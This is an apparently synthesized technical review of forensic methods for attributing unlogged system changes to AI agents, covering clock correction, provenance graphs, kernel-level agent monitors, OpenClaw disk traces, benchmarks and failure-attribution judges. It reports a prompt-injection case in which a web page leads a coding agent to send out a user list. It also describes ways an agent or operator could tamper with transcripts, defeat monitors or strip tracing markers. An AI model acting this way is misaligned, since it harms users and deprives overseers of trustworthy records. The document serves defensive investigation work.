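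To measure the error, the investigator looks for a reference event, one that both the server and a system with a more reliable clock recorded. Suppose the backup system, which checks its clock against a time service, connected to the server at 02:00:00, and the server recorded the connection at 01:25:00. The server was then 35 minutes slow. Clocks also drift, so she needs a second event. The backup system connected again at 06:00:00 and the server recorded 05:24:56, so the server's clock had lost four more seconds in four hours, or one second an hour. The error when the folder appeared was about 35 minutes and 1 second, which gives a corrected time of 03:06:08.

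This correction assumes that the clock drifted steadily. If someone reset it at 04:00, she needs a third reference event to detect the jump. An error of a whole number of hours is more likely to come from a time-zone or daylight-saving setting than from a faulty clock.

A person or an agent can also falsify a file's timestamp without changing the system clock. On Linux, a file's owner can use a standard command to set the time of its last content change to any value. This updates the time of the last metadata change, which the command can't set. A file whose contents supposedly last changed in March, but whose metadata changed at 02:33 last night, therefore deserves a closer look. The mismatch may still be harmless, because unpacking an archive can also produce it.

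Some evidence of the order of events doesn't depend on clocks. Positions in a write-ahead log only increase, so if a later entry has an earlier timestamp, either the clock moved backwards or someone altered a record. Similarly, a server can't receive a request before the sender sends it. If the server's timestamp for a request is 90 seconds earlier than the sender's, the two clocks disagree by at least 90 seconds.

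### Tracing a change back through processes and files

Even with correct times, the investigator knows only that the agent was active when the account appeared. A provenance graph can connect the agent to the account's creation, because it links each process to the files it read and wrote and to the processes it started. According to *SLEUTH* (2018), BackTracker (2003) was one of the first systems to use such graphs to trace an intrusion to its origin. It started from an alert and followed the links backwards, and a later version did so across several machines.

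For svc-build7, the investigator would start from the file that lists the server's users. The graph might show that an account-creation program wrote to this file, that a command shell started the program, and that the agent's process started the shell. This requires the operating system to have been recording such events before the incident, and *SherAgent* (2026) notes that one missing link can stop the search.

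More often the graph has too many links. Suppose a process runs for a week, reads 1,000 files and then writes 500. The recorder captures each read and write but not which input affected which output, so every file read is a possible cause of every file written, making 500,000 possible dependencies. *HADES* (2024) describes this problem, called dependency explosion, both within long-running processes and across machines. *ProGQL* (2025) traces it to the usual practice of linking events based mainly on which happened first. The resulting graphs can exceed a million links and include much routine activity, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025).

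One remedy is to divide a long-running process into shorter units. The BEEP system treats each pass through a program's main loop as a separate unit, so that a web server's reply to one request no longer appears to depend on every earlier request. Other methods keep only unusual links, assuming that every attack involves some. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, cites gitpwnd as a counterexample because it uses only ordinary Git operations. The survey concludes that such methods only reduce the problem, and that the fundamental solution is to record activity in finer detail.

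An agent's work is harder to divide this way. An investigator could treat each tool call as a unit, but the agent keeps earlier text in its context, the text that the model receives at each step. A web page read in the first minute can therefore influence a command run in the third hour. Sardianos and colleagues consider this explosion worse than the original one, because any word in a shared context might be a cause of any later action. They would group the text by source and time of arrival, then replay the run without one group to see whether the action changes. This method requires a record of the context, which an investigator without a transcript doesn't have.

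Sardianos and colleagues also object that when one agent influences another through text, the provenance graph has no link for that influence. If one agent asks another in a chat message to create an account, the operating system records that two programs exchanged data with a chat server, but not the request. The objection is weaker when the message passes through a local file, because the graph then links the agent that wrote the file to the agent that read it. That link still shows only that the second agent read the file, not that it acted on the request.

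### Monitors built for agents

Several recent systems record agents from the operating system instead of relying on the agent's own software, but they help only if they were installed before the incident. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to capture both the agent's exchanges with its model and its actions on the machine. It matches the two using three clues: which process started which, whether an action followed a model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name or command in the response reappears in the action. An action that the agent schedules for two hours later would miss the time window, leaving only the other two clues. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's user list to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence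 as 521 events and merged them into 37. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks an agent's influence through files. The monitor marks the agent's process, then passes the mark to any process it starts, any file that a marked process writes, and any process that reads a marked file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. The monitor rebuilt the full chain in all 30 runs of each of four configurations, while Langfuse, a tool that records only what instrumented applications report, could not trace the chain past the file. Monitoring caused a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%.

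All 120 runs used the same scripted scenario, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would do as well on a busy server. The file marks also disappear when the machine restarts. When a marked process ends, the monitor marks its parent too, even if the parent used nothing from it, so the mark can spread to processes that the agent never influenced. The design also relies on the agent never gaining control of the kernel, which is risky if the agent has administrator rights.

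Investigators can also make errors when matching a command in a transcript to the process that carried it out. The software in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) proposes a match only if exactly one suitable process appears in a search window of up to three seconds. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left a similar one, the software could name the wrong process. This error again comes from the closed-world assumption, because the only candidate on record may not be the only one that existed.

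Such records can omit processes. ExecWeave's portable recorder checks the list of running processes at intervals. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials, but at 500-millisecond intervals it detected none. It reports file changes without identifying the process responsible. It also made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer, although the highest figure came from a task that normally takes less than a tenth of a second.

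### Where the trail stops at an account

Even a complete audit log may identify only an account, because the server checks a password or token, which doesn't identify the person or program using it. On OpenAI's package server, for example, many workloads shared a credential.

Personal accounts have the same weakness. *AgenTag* (2026) notes that work an agent submits under its user's account appears to be human. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends delegated access, in which the agent acts on the user's behalf but remains identifiable as a separate party. This would distinguish the agent from its user, but 40 runs sharing one agent identity would still look alike.

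To tell apart the users of a shared account, an investigator needs something that differed between them, such as a network address. Suppose the audit log links a deletion at 14:10 to session 8812, and the sign-in record shows that this session came from 10.0.4.17. If the container system's records show which run had that address at 14:10, she can identify the run that made the deletion. Containers often reuse addresses, so a clock error of a few minutes could lead her to the wrong run. If all the runs connect through one gateway, the server records the gateway's address for every run, so the address can't distinguish them.

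### Asking the vendor to find the run

When an outside party's agent causes the harm, the victim has no container records. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe how the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor that hosts the model. The victim, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, can observe the agent's actions but not the account that paid for the model. The vendor has the account and the text of each model call, but can't see what the agent did elsewhere.

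The proposed solution is to search for text that both the investigators and the vendor hold. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive string where the agent will read it, such as a reference code in a support message. It notes when the agent reads the string, then sends each participating vendor the string and a narrow time window that allows for processing delays and clock differences. The vendor searches its own logs for model calls containing the string and identifies the session and account behind them, without showing the requester other customers' text.

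The procedure is designed for an agent that is still active or likely to return. For a past incident, the investigator has to find distinctive text that the agent has already read. Chocron and colleagues' definition allows any passage that is long enough and unique within the window, so an error message with a unique request number could work if the vendor still has its logs.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, a simple text search found every planted code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it because agent software often strips or summarises a web page first. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also have another program reword everything the agent reads, which destroys exact codes. For such cases, the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout, and look for a combination of them.

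With five of these markers in a conversation and at least three required for a match, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. At that rate, 10,000 unmarked conversations within the window would produce about 150 false matches, so the vendor would have a list of candidates to review rather than a single identification. Detection fell to 19.2% when an operator who knew every possible marker rewrote the ones it found. In a separate test with nine markers, similar rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7% and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation and doesn't cover models that operators run on their own hardware.

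A match proves only that a session received the text. But the vendor's log also holds the model's output, which may include the command that created svc-build7. The investigator can then compare the time of the command with the corrected creation time of the account's folder to check whether the command took effect.

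## Laboratory comparisons of a system before and after known actions

To interpret a trace, an investigator has to know which actions leave it. She can find out by performing an action on a test machine and comparing copies of the disk from before and after, a method known as differential forensic analysis. The changes are the action's fingerprint, which she can look for on the machine from the incident. Finding a fingerprint is still good evidence with AI agents, but failing to find one proves much less than it would for ordinary software, because an agent may carry out the same request in different ways.

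### From two disk images to a fingerprint

*A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* (Garfinkel, Nelson and Young, 2012) set out formal rules for before-and-after comparisons of disks, which examiners were already making. The examiner takes a baseline image A and a later image B. Software extracts features from both, such as files or email addresses, and finds a set of operations that would turn A into B. A feature found only in B counts as created, and one found only in A counts as deleted. If a file has the same contents under a new name, the software reports a renaming, whereas a simple comparison of file lists would report a deletion and an unrelated creation.

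R is only one of the ways to get from snapshot A to snapshot B, as would be true for any two snapshots. In a laboratory, the examiner avoids most of this ambiguity by performing only one action between snapshots.

The computer's own background activity is harder to avoid. Garfinkel and colleagues tested their software on M57-Patents, a staged scenario for which researchers copied the disks of a small simulated company every day for three weeks. Software updates and routine Windows activity accounted for most of the differences. The scenario's police knew they were looking for pictures, so an examiner could keep only the JPEG files, which reduced one comparison to just over 300 files. An investigator who finds an unexplained user account can't filter this way until she knows which kinds of files creating it would have affected.

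Repeating the action also filters out unrelated changes. Groß, Ahmadova and Müller (2019), in *Analyzing Android's File-Based Encryption*, performed each action ten times on a phone and kept the changes that appeared in nearly every repetition. Changes made by a software update that ran during only one repetition would be excluded.

Some differences need further checking even after this. A file that is new in B should have a date between the times the two images were taken. If it doesn't, someone may have planted the file or changed the clock, but Garfinkel and colleagues also list innocent explanations, such as a copy command that preserves the original file's date. The examiner's software may also be wrong. The team noticed subtle bugs in their own disk-comparison program only when they tried to explain its behaviour using the formal rules.

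They also give little weight to data that disappears between images, since ordinary use overwrites old files. That advice concerns fragments recovered from anywhere on a disk, including deleted files. The 100 missing customer rows are different, because a database doesn't normally delete live rows without an instruction to do so.

### How well fingerprints identify actions

In *Forensic Application-Fingerprinting based on file system Metadata*, Kälber, Dewald and Freiling (2013) automatically built fingerprints from the timestamps Windows keeps for each file. According to Groß and colleagues, Kälber's team tested the method on the email program Thunderbird and the messaging program ICQ. The team found that they could reconstruct the actions of different applications even when those actions used some of the same files. This is encouraging for real investigations, where several programs often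 use the same file.

Some timestamps also show when the action happened. In *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis*, James, Gladyshev and Zhu (2011) call a timestamp "core" if only one action can update it, so its value is approximately the time of that action. They expect "supporting" timestamps to fall at or before the time the action last happened. If a core timestamp is 14:10, the action last happened at about 14:10, while a supporting timestamp of 14:10 shows only that it last happened then or later.

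Groß and colleagues had much more success identifying installed apps than identifying what people did with them. They used file sizes to fingerprint 3,903 installation packages, covering different versions of 1,326 Android apps, and no two apps had the same fingerprint. When they installed 132 randomly chosen apps on a test phone, they identified every app and determined when it was installed to within seconds.

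They then tested nine actions in WhatsApp, such as sending a message or receiving a photo, and found no change that was unique to any of them. Every action updated the app's databases. On an encrypted phone with hidden file names, they could distinguish only two broad events, the exchange of a text message and the exchange of a photo, and could not tell sending from receiving. In their tests, they could always identify a photo exchange if it was the last action. If another action followed, it overwrote some of the timestamps and left only a partial match.

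Servers offer more material for fingerprints. In *Efficient Fingerprint Matching for Forensic Event Reconstruction*, Latzo (2021) calculated fingerprints on a Linux server running services such as WordPress and Docker containers. He used data from the server's ordinary logs and from records of system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system), which many servers don't keep by default.

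### The OpenClaw experiments

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. It takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp and can run commands, edit files and schedule tasks. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) used differential analysis to find out what OpenClaw leaves on a disk.

They first read its source code to learn where it might store data. They then prepared a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could copy at any point, with the Debian 13 version of Linux. After saving a baseline disk image without OpenClaw, they installed the agent, set it up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents (helper agents for smaller tasks). They saved a new image after each action and compared it with the previous one, using a version of the program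 that Garfinkel and colleagues had described. The program reports five categories of change:

- the creation of a file or directory
- its deletion
- its renaming
- a change to its contents
- a change to its timestamps

Gruber and Hilgert filtered out background activity, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with their instructions to the agent. Nearly all of OpenClaw's data was in a hidden directory called .openclaw in the user's home folder. They sorted the traces into five groups by what an investigator can learn from them.

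| Group of traces | Question it helps to answer | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Why did the agent choose this action? | Reasoning text in transcripts, if the model's provider supplies it |
| Identity and configuration | What could the agent do? | The settings file openclaw.json, its backups and stored credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information did the agent have? | Memory files and a database for searching them |
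| Communication | Who asked the agent for what? | Messages in transcripts, and photos or voice notes from users |
| Actions and effects | What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results in transcripts, and records of scheduled jobs |

The groups also covered all the AI-specific traces that other researchers had listed for ChatGPT's mobile app and for AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. This is a weak test, because the groups are broad enough to include most things an AI system could store.

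The transcripts contribute to all five groups. OpenClaw keeps them in a "sessions" folder for each agent, with one file per session and an index called sessions.json. If someone deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, adding the word "deleted" and the time. An investigator who relied on the index would miss the renamed transcript, so she should also list the folder's contents.

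She can also mistake who gave an instruction, because when the main agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the request as coming from a user. To find the real source, she has to follow the session identifiers back to the main agent's transcript. OpenClaw's separate register of subagents can help, but by default OpenClaw may remove an entry within 60 minutes of the subagent starting.

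Transcripts can expose an unlogged change. They include the text that the agent read from a file or wrote to it with its editing tools, so an investigator can recover earlier versions of the file. If the current version differs from the last one in the transcript, something other than those recorded edits changed it. The user may have edited the file in a text editor, or the agent may have changed it with a shell command, which the investigator would have to look for separately.

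### Comparing the log with the transcript

OpenClaw also writes a running log of its activity to a different folder, /tmp/openclaw, usually one file per day. The logging software deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up or its settings change. The 24-hour limit is fixed in the program's code. Restarting OpenClaw two days after an incident could therefore destroy the log of that incident, so an investigator should copy the folder before restarting anything.

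The log is valuable as a second record of each tool call, because OpenClaw writes the call's identifier in both the log and the transcript. If an identifier appears in the log but not in any transcript, Gruber and Hilgert consider it a possible sign that someone tampered with the transcript. The investigator should first search the renamed transcripts, since the call may belong to a deleted session. A crash before OpenClaw saved the transcript might also explain the missing identifier.

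Even if the mismatch results from tampering, it doesn't show who edited the transcript. The user could have done so, or an agent with permission to run commands as that user. Either could also have removed the matching log entry, so finding no mismatch doesn't prove that the transcript is complete. After a day or so, there may be no log left to compare.

### Identical requests with different traces

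Gruber and Hilgert's most important finding is that the same request didn't always leave the same traces, even under conditions as similar as they could make them. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of tasks that it checks periodically. An examiner who had tested the request only once might have recorded the scheduled job as the trace to look for, then missed the edited file in a real case.

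They attribute the variation to three things. The model chooses its output partly at random, OpenClaw adds text to the model's input from memory and workspace files that change over time, and outside services may respond differently from one run to the next. Restoring the same disk image before each test would bring back the old memory files but leave the other two sources of variation.

Configuration files, stored credentials, the directory layout and the general pattern of file creation stayed the same across runs. The model's reasoning text, its choice of tools and the notes it saved to memory varied. Groß and colleagues found a similar contrast between installing an app and using it. The stable files can show that OpenClaw was on the machine and what it had permission to do, but an investigator usually needs the traces that vary to attribute a particular change.

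The variation also makes the usual way of removing noise, which is to keep only changes found in nearly every run, unreliable. If the agent creates a scheduled job in 60% of test runs, this rule would discard the job as background activity. An examiner testing an agent should instead record how often each change appears and compare that with how often it appears when the agent is on but receives no request.

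### What a missing trace is worth

Those frequencies determine how much a match or a missing trace should count. Suppose an ordinary script leaves a certain trace 99% of the time, and the trace is present 1% of the time when something else made the change. Finding the trace gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, in favour of the script. Not finding it gives 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 99 to 1 against the script.

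If the suspect is instead an agent that leaves the trace only 60% of the time, a match still favours the agent by 60 to 1 (0.60 ÷ 0.01), but a missing trace counts against it by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.40). Starting from even odds, a missing trace would reduce the probability that the script was responsible to 1%, but would reduce the probability that the agent was responsible only to 29%.

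She can recover much of this lost weight by looking for every form the action might take. Say the agent creates a scheduled job in 60% of runs, edits the text file in 35% and does neither in 5%. If other causes would produce either change 2% of the time, finding neither gives 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 20 to 1 against the agent. Finding either gives 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or about 48 to 1 in favour of the agent, slightly less than before because the wider search allows more accidental matches.

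These figures are invented, and Gruber and Hilgert don't report how often each form of the reminder occurred. An examiner would need many test runs to estimate those rates. Even if the agent did one or the other in all 30 runs, the true rate of doing neither could be as high as about 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, finding neither would be evidence of only about 10 to 1 against the agent's involvement.

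A missing trace is more reliable evidence when the trace would be recorded regardless of the model's choices. OpenClaw normally stores a transcript for a session whichever tool the model chooses. If a complete copy of the sessions folder contained nothing for the relevant night, that would be stronger evidence against the agent's involvement than a missing scheduled job. But the investigator would first have to rule out that someone had deleted the file outside OpenClaw.

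It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert studied one agent on one operating system, and the agent's code was changing quickly while they worked. They examined only the disk, not memory or network traffic, and didn't test how long the traces last. Because they tested only one agent, their results show that an agent's traces can vary but not how much other agents' traces vary. Investigators should therefore repeat the tests with the version of the agent involved in the incident, and be cautious about drawing conclusions from a trace's absence in a disk image taken months later.

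### Benchmarks in which only the agent can write

Researchers who test agents often infer what an agent did from the final state of a database, without needing to know which tool calls it made. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps share a database with 101 tables and about 370,000 rows, and after each task a program checks the database's final state against conditions that people wrote.

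*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a later benchmark, compares the states before and after more fully. It gives agents 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the data in its own part of a database. The software saves the tables before and after the run, then lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. The agent fails if it made any change that the task did not call for, except in fields that the test ignores, such as an automatic update time. For example, it fails if it creates two calendar events when the task was to create one.

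*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar comparison for 507 business cases, such as shop returns and insurance claims. The comparison detects extra effects, including duplicate records, but accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the right result.

Attributing every difference to the agent is reasonable in these tests because nothing else is supposed to write to the database. However, another program can still change it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading program resets the database and runs the correct solution to determine the expected result, but doesn't then restore the agent's version. The benchmark's own scores were unaffected because its software used the grader's answer without reading the database again. But a separate scoring program read the database after the session had ended, so it found the grader's work instead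 of the agent's. In one constructed test, an agent that said goodbye and changed nothing passed the database check.

Many more people and programs make changes on a live server than in a laboratory test. On the night svc-build7 appeared, snapshots taken immediately before and after the agent run would have ruled out the nightly job and the engineer, because both were active later. They would not have ruled out a program running at the same time as the agent. The investigator also has no list of expected changes. If she followed Agent-Diff's rule and treated every unexplained difference as the agent's side effect, she could blame the agent for routine maintenance.

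An operator can reproduce some of the benchmark's isolation by giving each agent run its own copy of a database and reviewing the diff before applying it to the shared one. If nothing else can write to the copy, any changes in it can be attributed to that run. This method doesn't cover actions outside the copy, such as sending an email or changing a setting on another server.

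## How accurately examiners and AI tools attribute actions

Researchers test how often human examiners and AI models find traces and interpret them correctly by giving them cases whose answers the researchers already know. In these tests, human examiners often disagree with one another, and AI models usually fail to find the exact step where a run went wrong, even when they have the transcript.

### Human examiners with the same evidence

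In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) studied whether examiners reach the same findings from the same evidence, and whether background information changes what they find. The study had 53 participants from eight countries and was the first designed for this purpose, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Berney-Edwards reports in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?* that the examiners found more or less evidence on a hard drive depending on what they knew about the case. Consistency between examiners was also low.

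A laboratory can reduce the effect of background information by withholding it. For svc-build7, the examiner could list the traces on the server before she learns that the team suspects the agent. Examiners may still disagree, so a second examiner should make a separate list, and the two should explain any differences. The Justice Gap quotes Sunde and Dror as seeing "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance" in digital examinations.

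Not finding a trace is also weaker evidence when examiners sometimes overlook traces. In the earlier example of a script that leaves a certain trace 99% of the time, not finding the trace counted 99 to 1 against the script being responsible. If the examiner overlooks one such trace in five, she will report nothing in about 21% of cases in which the script was responsible (1 − 0.99 × 0.8) and in about 99% of cases in which it wasn't. Not finding the trace then counts only about 5 to 1 against the script being responsible. Finding it still counts 99 to 1 in favour, provided she never reports a trace that isn't there.

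It is hard to predict which examiners will do well. Forensic Resources' *results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners* describes a study that compared examiners' test scores with their education, training, experience and workplace. Only completing a certification programme correlated with better scores. The programmes may teach useful skills, or better examiners may be more likely to complete them.

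### Finding the error in a transcript

AI models can read transcripts much faster than people, and researchers have tested them on a related task called failure attribution. A model, known as the judge, reads the transcript of a failed task that several agents worked on together, then names the agent responsible and the decisive step.

The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs, 126 from agent teams assembled by software and 58 from systems designed by people. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on runs from the software-assembled teams. When the judge read each transcript in one go, it named the right agent in 54% of runs but the right step in only 12.5%. Going through the transcript step by step raised its accuracy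 on steps to 26% but lowered its accuracy on agents to 35%.

The logs in the Who&When benchmark include the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from these logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three agent systems and includes the full input to each step, the tool records and a description of the system.

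Experts labelled TraceElephant's runs independently, then settled the uncertain cases together. They defined the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent accepts it, they attribute the failure to the fact-checking agent, because the run could still have recovered before the check.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to measure how much the judge's accuracy fell. These results are for the most accurate method that doesn't rerun the system, in which the judge is an agent that can search the transcript.

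| Records available to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript and system description | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

In these tests the judge also had the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, even with the complete record, the judge identified the responsible agent 59% of the time and the responsible step 26% of the time. Rerunning the system from a suspected step requires a working copy of the whole system. With the correct answer available, this raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33% and hardly changed agent accuracy.

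An investigator who uses a judge's verdict as evidence against a particular agent needs to know both how accurate the judge is and which agents it tends to name when it is wrong. Suppose a system has five agents, and the judge names the right one 66% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four. It will name any given innocent agent in 8.5% of runs, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 8 (0.66 ÷ 0.085). If half of its errors instead fall on the agent that coordinates the others, a verdict against the coordinator has a ratio of only about 4.

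Failure attribution also differs from finding out who made an unlogged change. The transcript already identifies the agent that took each step, and the judge has to decide which step was the mistake. An investigator with such a transcript could search for the command that created svc-build7, so a step accuracy of 30% doesn't mean that 70% of such searches would fail. The drop in accuracy each time records were removed is more relevant to unlogged changes. Even the hardest version of the test kept everything the agents wrote. An investigator without a transcript has much less, so accuracy with full logs is an optimistic guide to what she could achieve.

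Newer methods have improved on the early scores. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the judge find the part of the transcript that contains the failure before it looks for the exact step, and reports gains in step accuracy of up to 24.27% on Who&When. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained for the task that beats Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had the best step accuracy of those compared on both parts of Who&When. But all the methods in that comparison were much less accurate at finding the step than at naming the agent, and the new method was less accurate at naming the agent in some longer runs.

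### Problems with the answer key

All these scores depend on human labels, which become less reliable as runs get longer. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a common scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps. The incident transcripts that METR read were often millions of tokens long, so people might find it even harder to agree on a decisive step in them.

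Some disagreements about attribution may have no single correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats attribution as ambiguous and introduces a benchmark that allows for several expert views of the same failure. In TraceElephant's example, blaming the agent that invented the fact is also reasonable, but the scoring would count that answer as wrong.

The labels can also omit the real cause, which is a more serious problem for investigators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs of Magentic-One, in which one agent coordinates several specialists. In 25 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The existing labels list the coordinator as the cause in four of these runs and another agent in the other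 21. They have no category for a fault in the surrounding software, so a judge that correctly identified the script would get no credit.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure, then labelled the remaining 88. This makes sense for testing how well a method finds agents' mistakes. But leaving out every case that would violate the closed-world assumption builds that assumption into the benchmark. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can tell if an agent was to blame at all, which is often the first thing an incident investigator needs to know.

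### Scores that come from clues in the test

Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its software replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then introduces an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs where the error turned success into failure, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcript.

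However, the introduced errors can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of the benchmark's runs, all from an agent that plays text games. In one, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found the book. A judge can only see that this is wrong by comparing the claim with an earlier step. A simple word-based classifier found the error in all 311 runs, even though it read each step separately and so couldn't compare them. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%.

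An even simpler clue appeared in 310 of the 311 runs. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the introduced error, because the software resumed the run without recording any. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields with plausible text, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of judges without this training fell by at most 9. The two smallest trained judges lost nearly all their accuracy, while the two larger ones still found about two-thirds of the errors. All four had scored almost the same on the original runs, so a developer couldn't have used those scores to choose between them.

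Xu and Gao also tested methods on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes introduced errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the first faulty turn.

| Method | Introduced errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal values | 77.8% | 30.9% |
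| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The two general-purpose models did much better than the classifiers on the natural failures, which are closer to what an investigator would face. There were only 55 natural failures, and most came from a different kind of task than the introduced errors, which may explain part of the gap.

Scoring rules can also hide poor performance. On Aegis, a benchmark in which more than one agent may be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% when partial credit was given, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. An investigator who must decide which of several agents to shut down needs the stricter measure.

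Some newer tests remove at least part of the unfair help. *BLADE* (2026), for example, withholds the correct answer to the task and deletes data that would reveal where the benchmark's software introduced an error.

### Identifying authors after the names are gone

Nian and colleagues tried to identify which agent wrote which part of a text from the text alone. Their method must be set up beforehand because it relies on a hidden statistical signal that each agent leaves as it writes. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. The software uses a different secret key for each agent to shift these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding text. A reader wouldn't notice the shift, and it didn't significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

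An auditor who holds all the keys can later test the text against each one. For every token j and agent a, the software calculates a score x_j(a) for how well the token fits that agent's key. It then averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)] ÷ w

The average score should be close to zero for an agent that didn't write the passage. The real author's scores tend to be slightly positive, and this is easier to see with more text. The software splits the text where the best-fitting key changes and assigns each part to an agent. It worked best with windows of 64 tokens. Shorter windows gave noisier scores, while much longer ones could span several agents' text.

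Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use the results to argue that some responsibility remains recoverable when ordinary logs are missing. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the agent that wrote them, across nine settings with teams of four, five or six agents arranged as a star, a chain or a tree. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, which had the text but no keys, scored below 33% on the same measure, token accuracy. Random guessing would score 25% with four agents that write equal amounts, so these models could tell very little from style and content.

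The other main figure measures how often a judge could name the agent responsible for a failure. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts but kept the text, and their method then restored the identities from the hidden signals. The judge succeeded in 21.51% to 24.45% of runs with the signals, depending on how it read the transcript, and in 0% to 4.17% without them.

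That comparison makes the method look better than it is. The judge without the signals scored near zero because the transcript no longer contained any names for it to give. Guessing at random from a list of four agents would be right 25% of the time, or 20% with a list of five. The token accuracy shows that the method does recover useful information about authorship, but 24% is too low to act on. The same judge was right in 33% to 54% of runs on the original transcripts, which included names.

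Before an incident, someone has to install the software on every agent, give each a different key, and keep a register of the keys. The operator needs control over how the model chooses its tokens, which a customer using a hosted model may not have. Two runs that share a key would look the same, so telling them apart would require a separate key for each run. More than tripling the number of candidate keys left accuracy effectively unchanged, so a larger register shouldn't cause many more errors.

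The signal survives some editing. Replacing personal details with placeholders had little effect, while translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by just over five percentage points. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate, and did not test what happens when an agent or outsider deliberately removes or forges a signal.

In many incidents, no suitable text survives. Creating an account or deleting 100 customer rows may leave behind none of the agent's writing, and even a recovered shell command may be only a dozen tokens long. *TRACE* (2026) notes that logs don't preserve the stream of tokens the model produced, and that an agent often has only one sensible tool to choose, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. Some researchers therefore hide the signal in the agent's choice of actions, but detecting it requires a log of tool calls, which the investigator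 of an unlogged change doesn't have.

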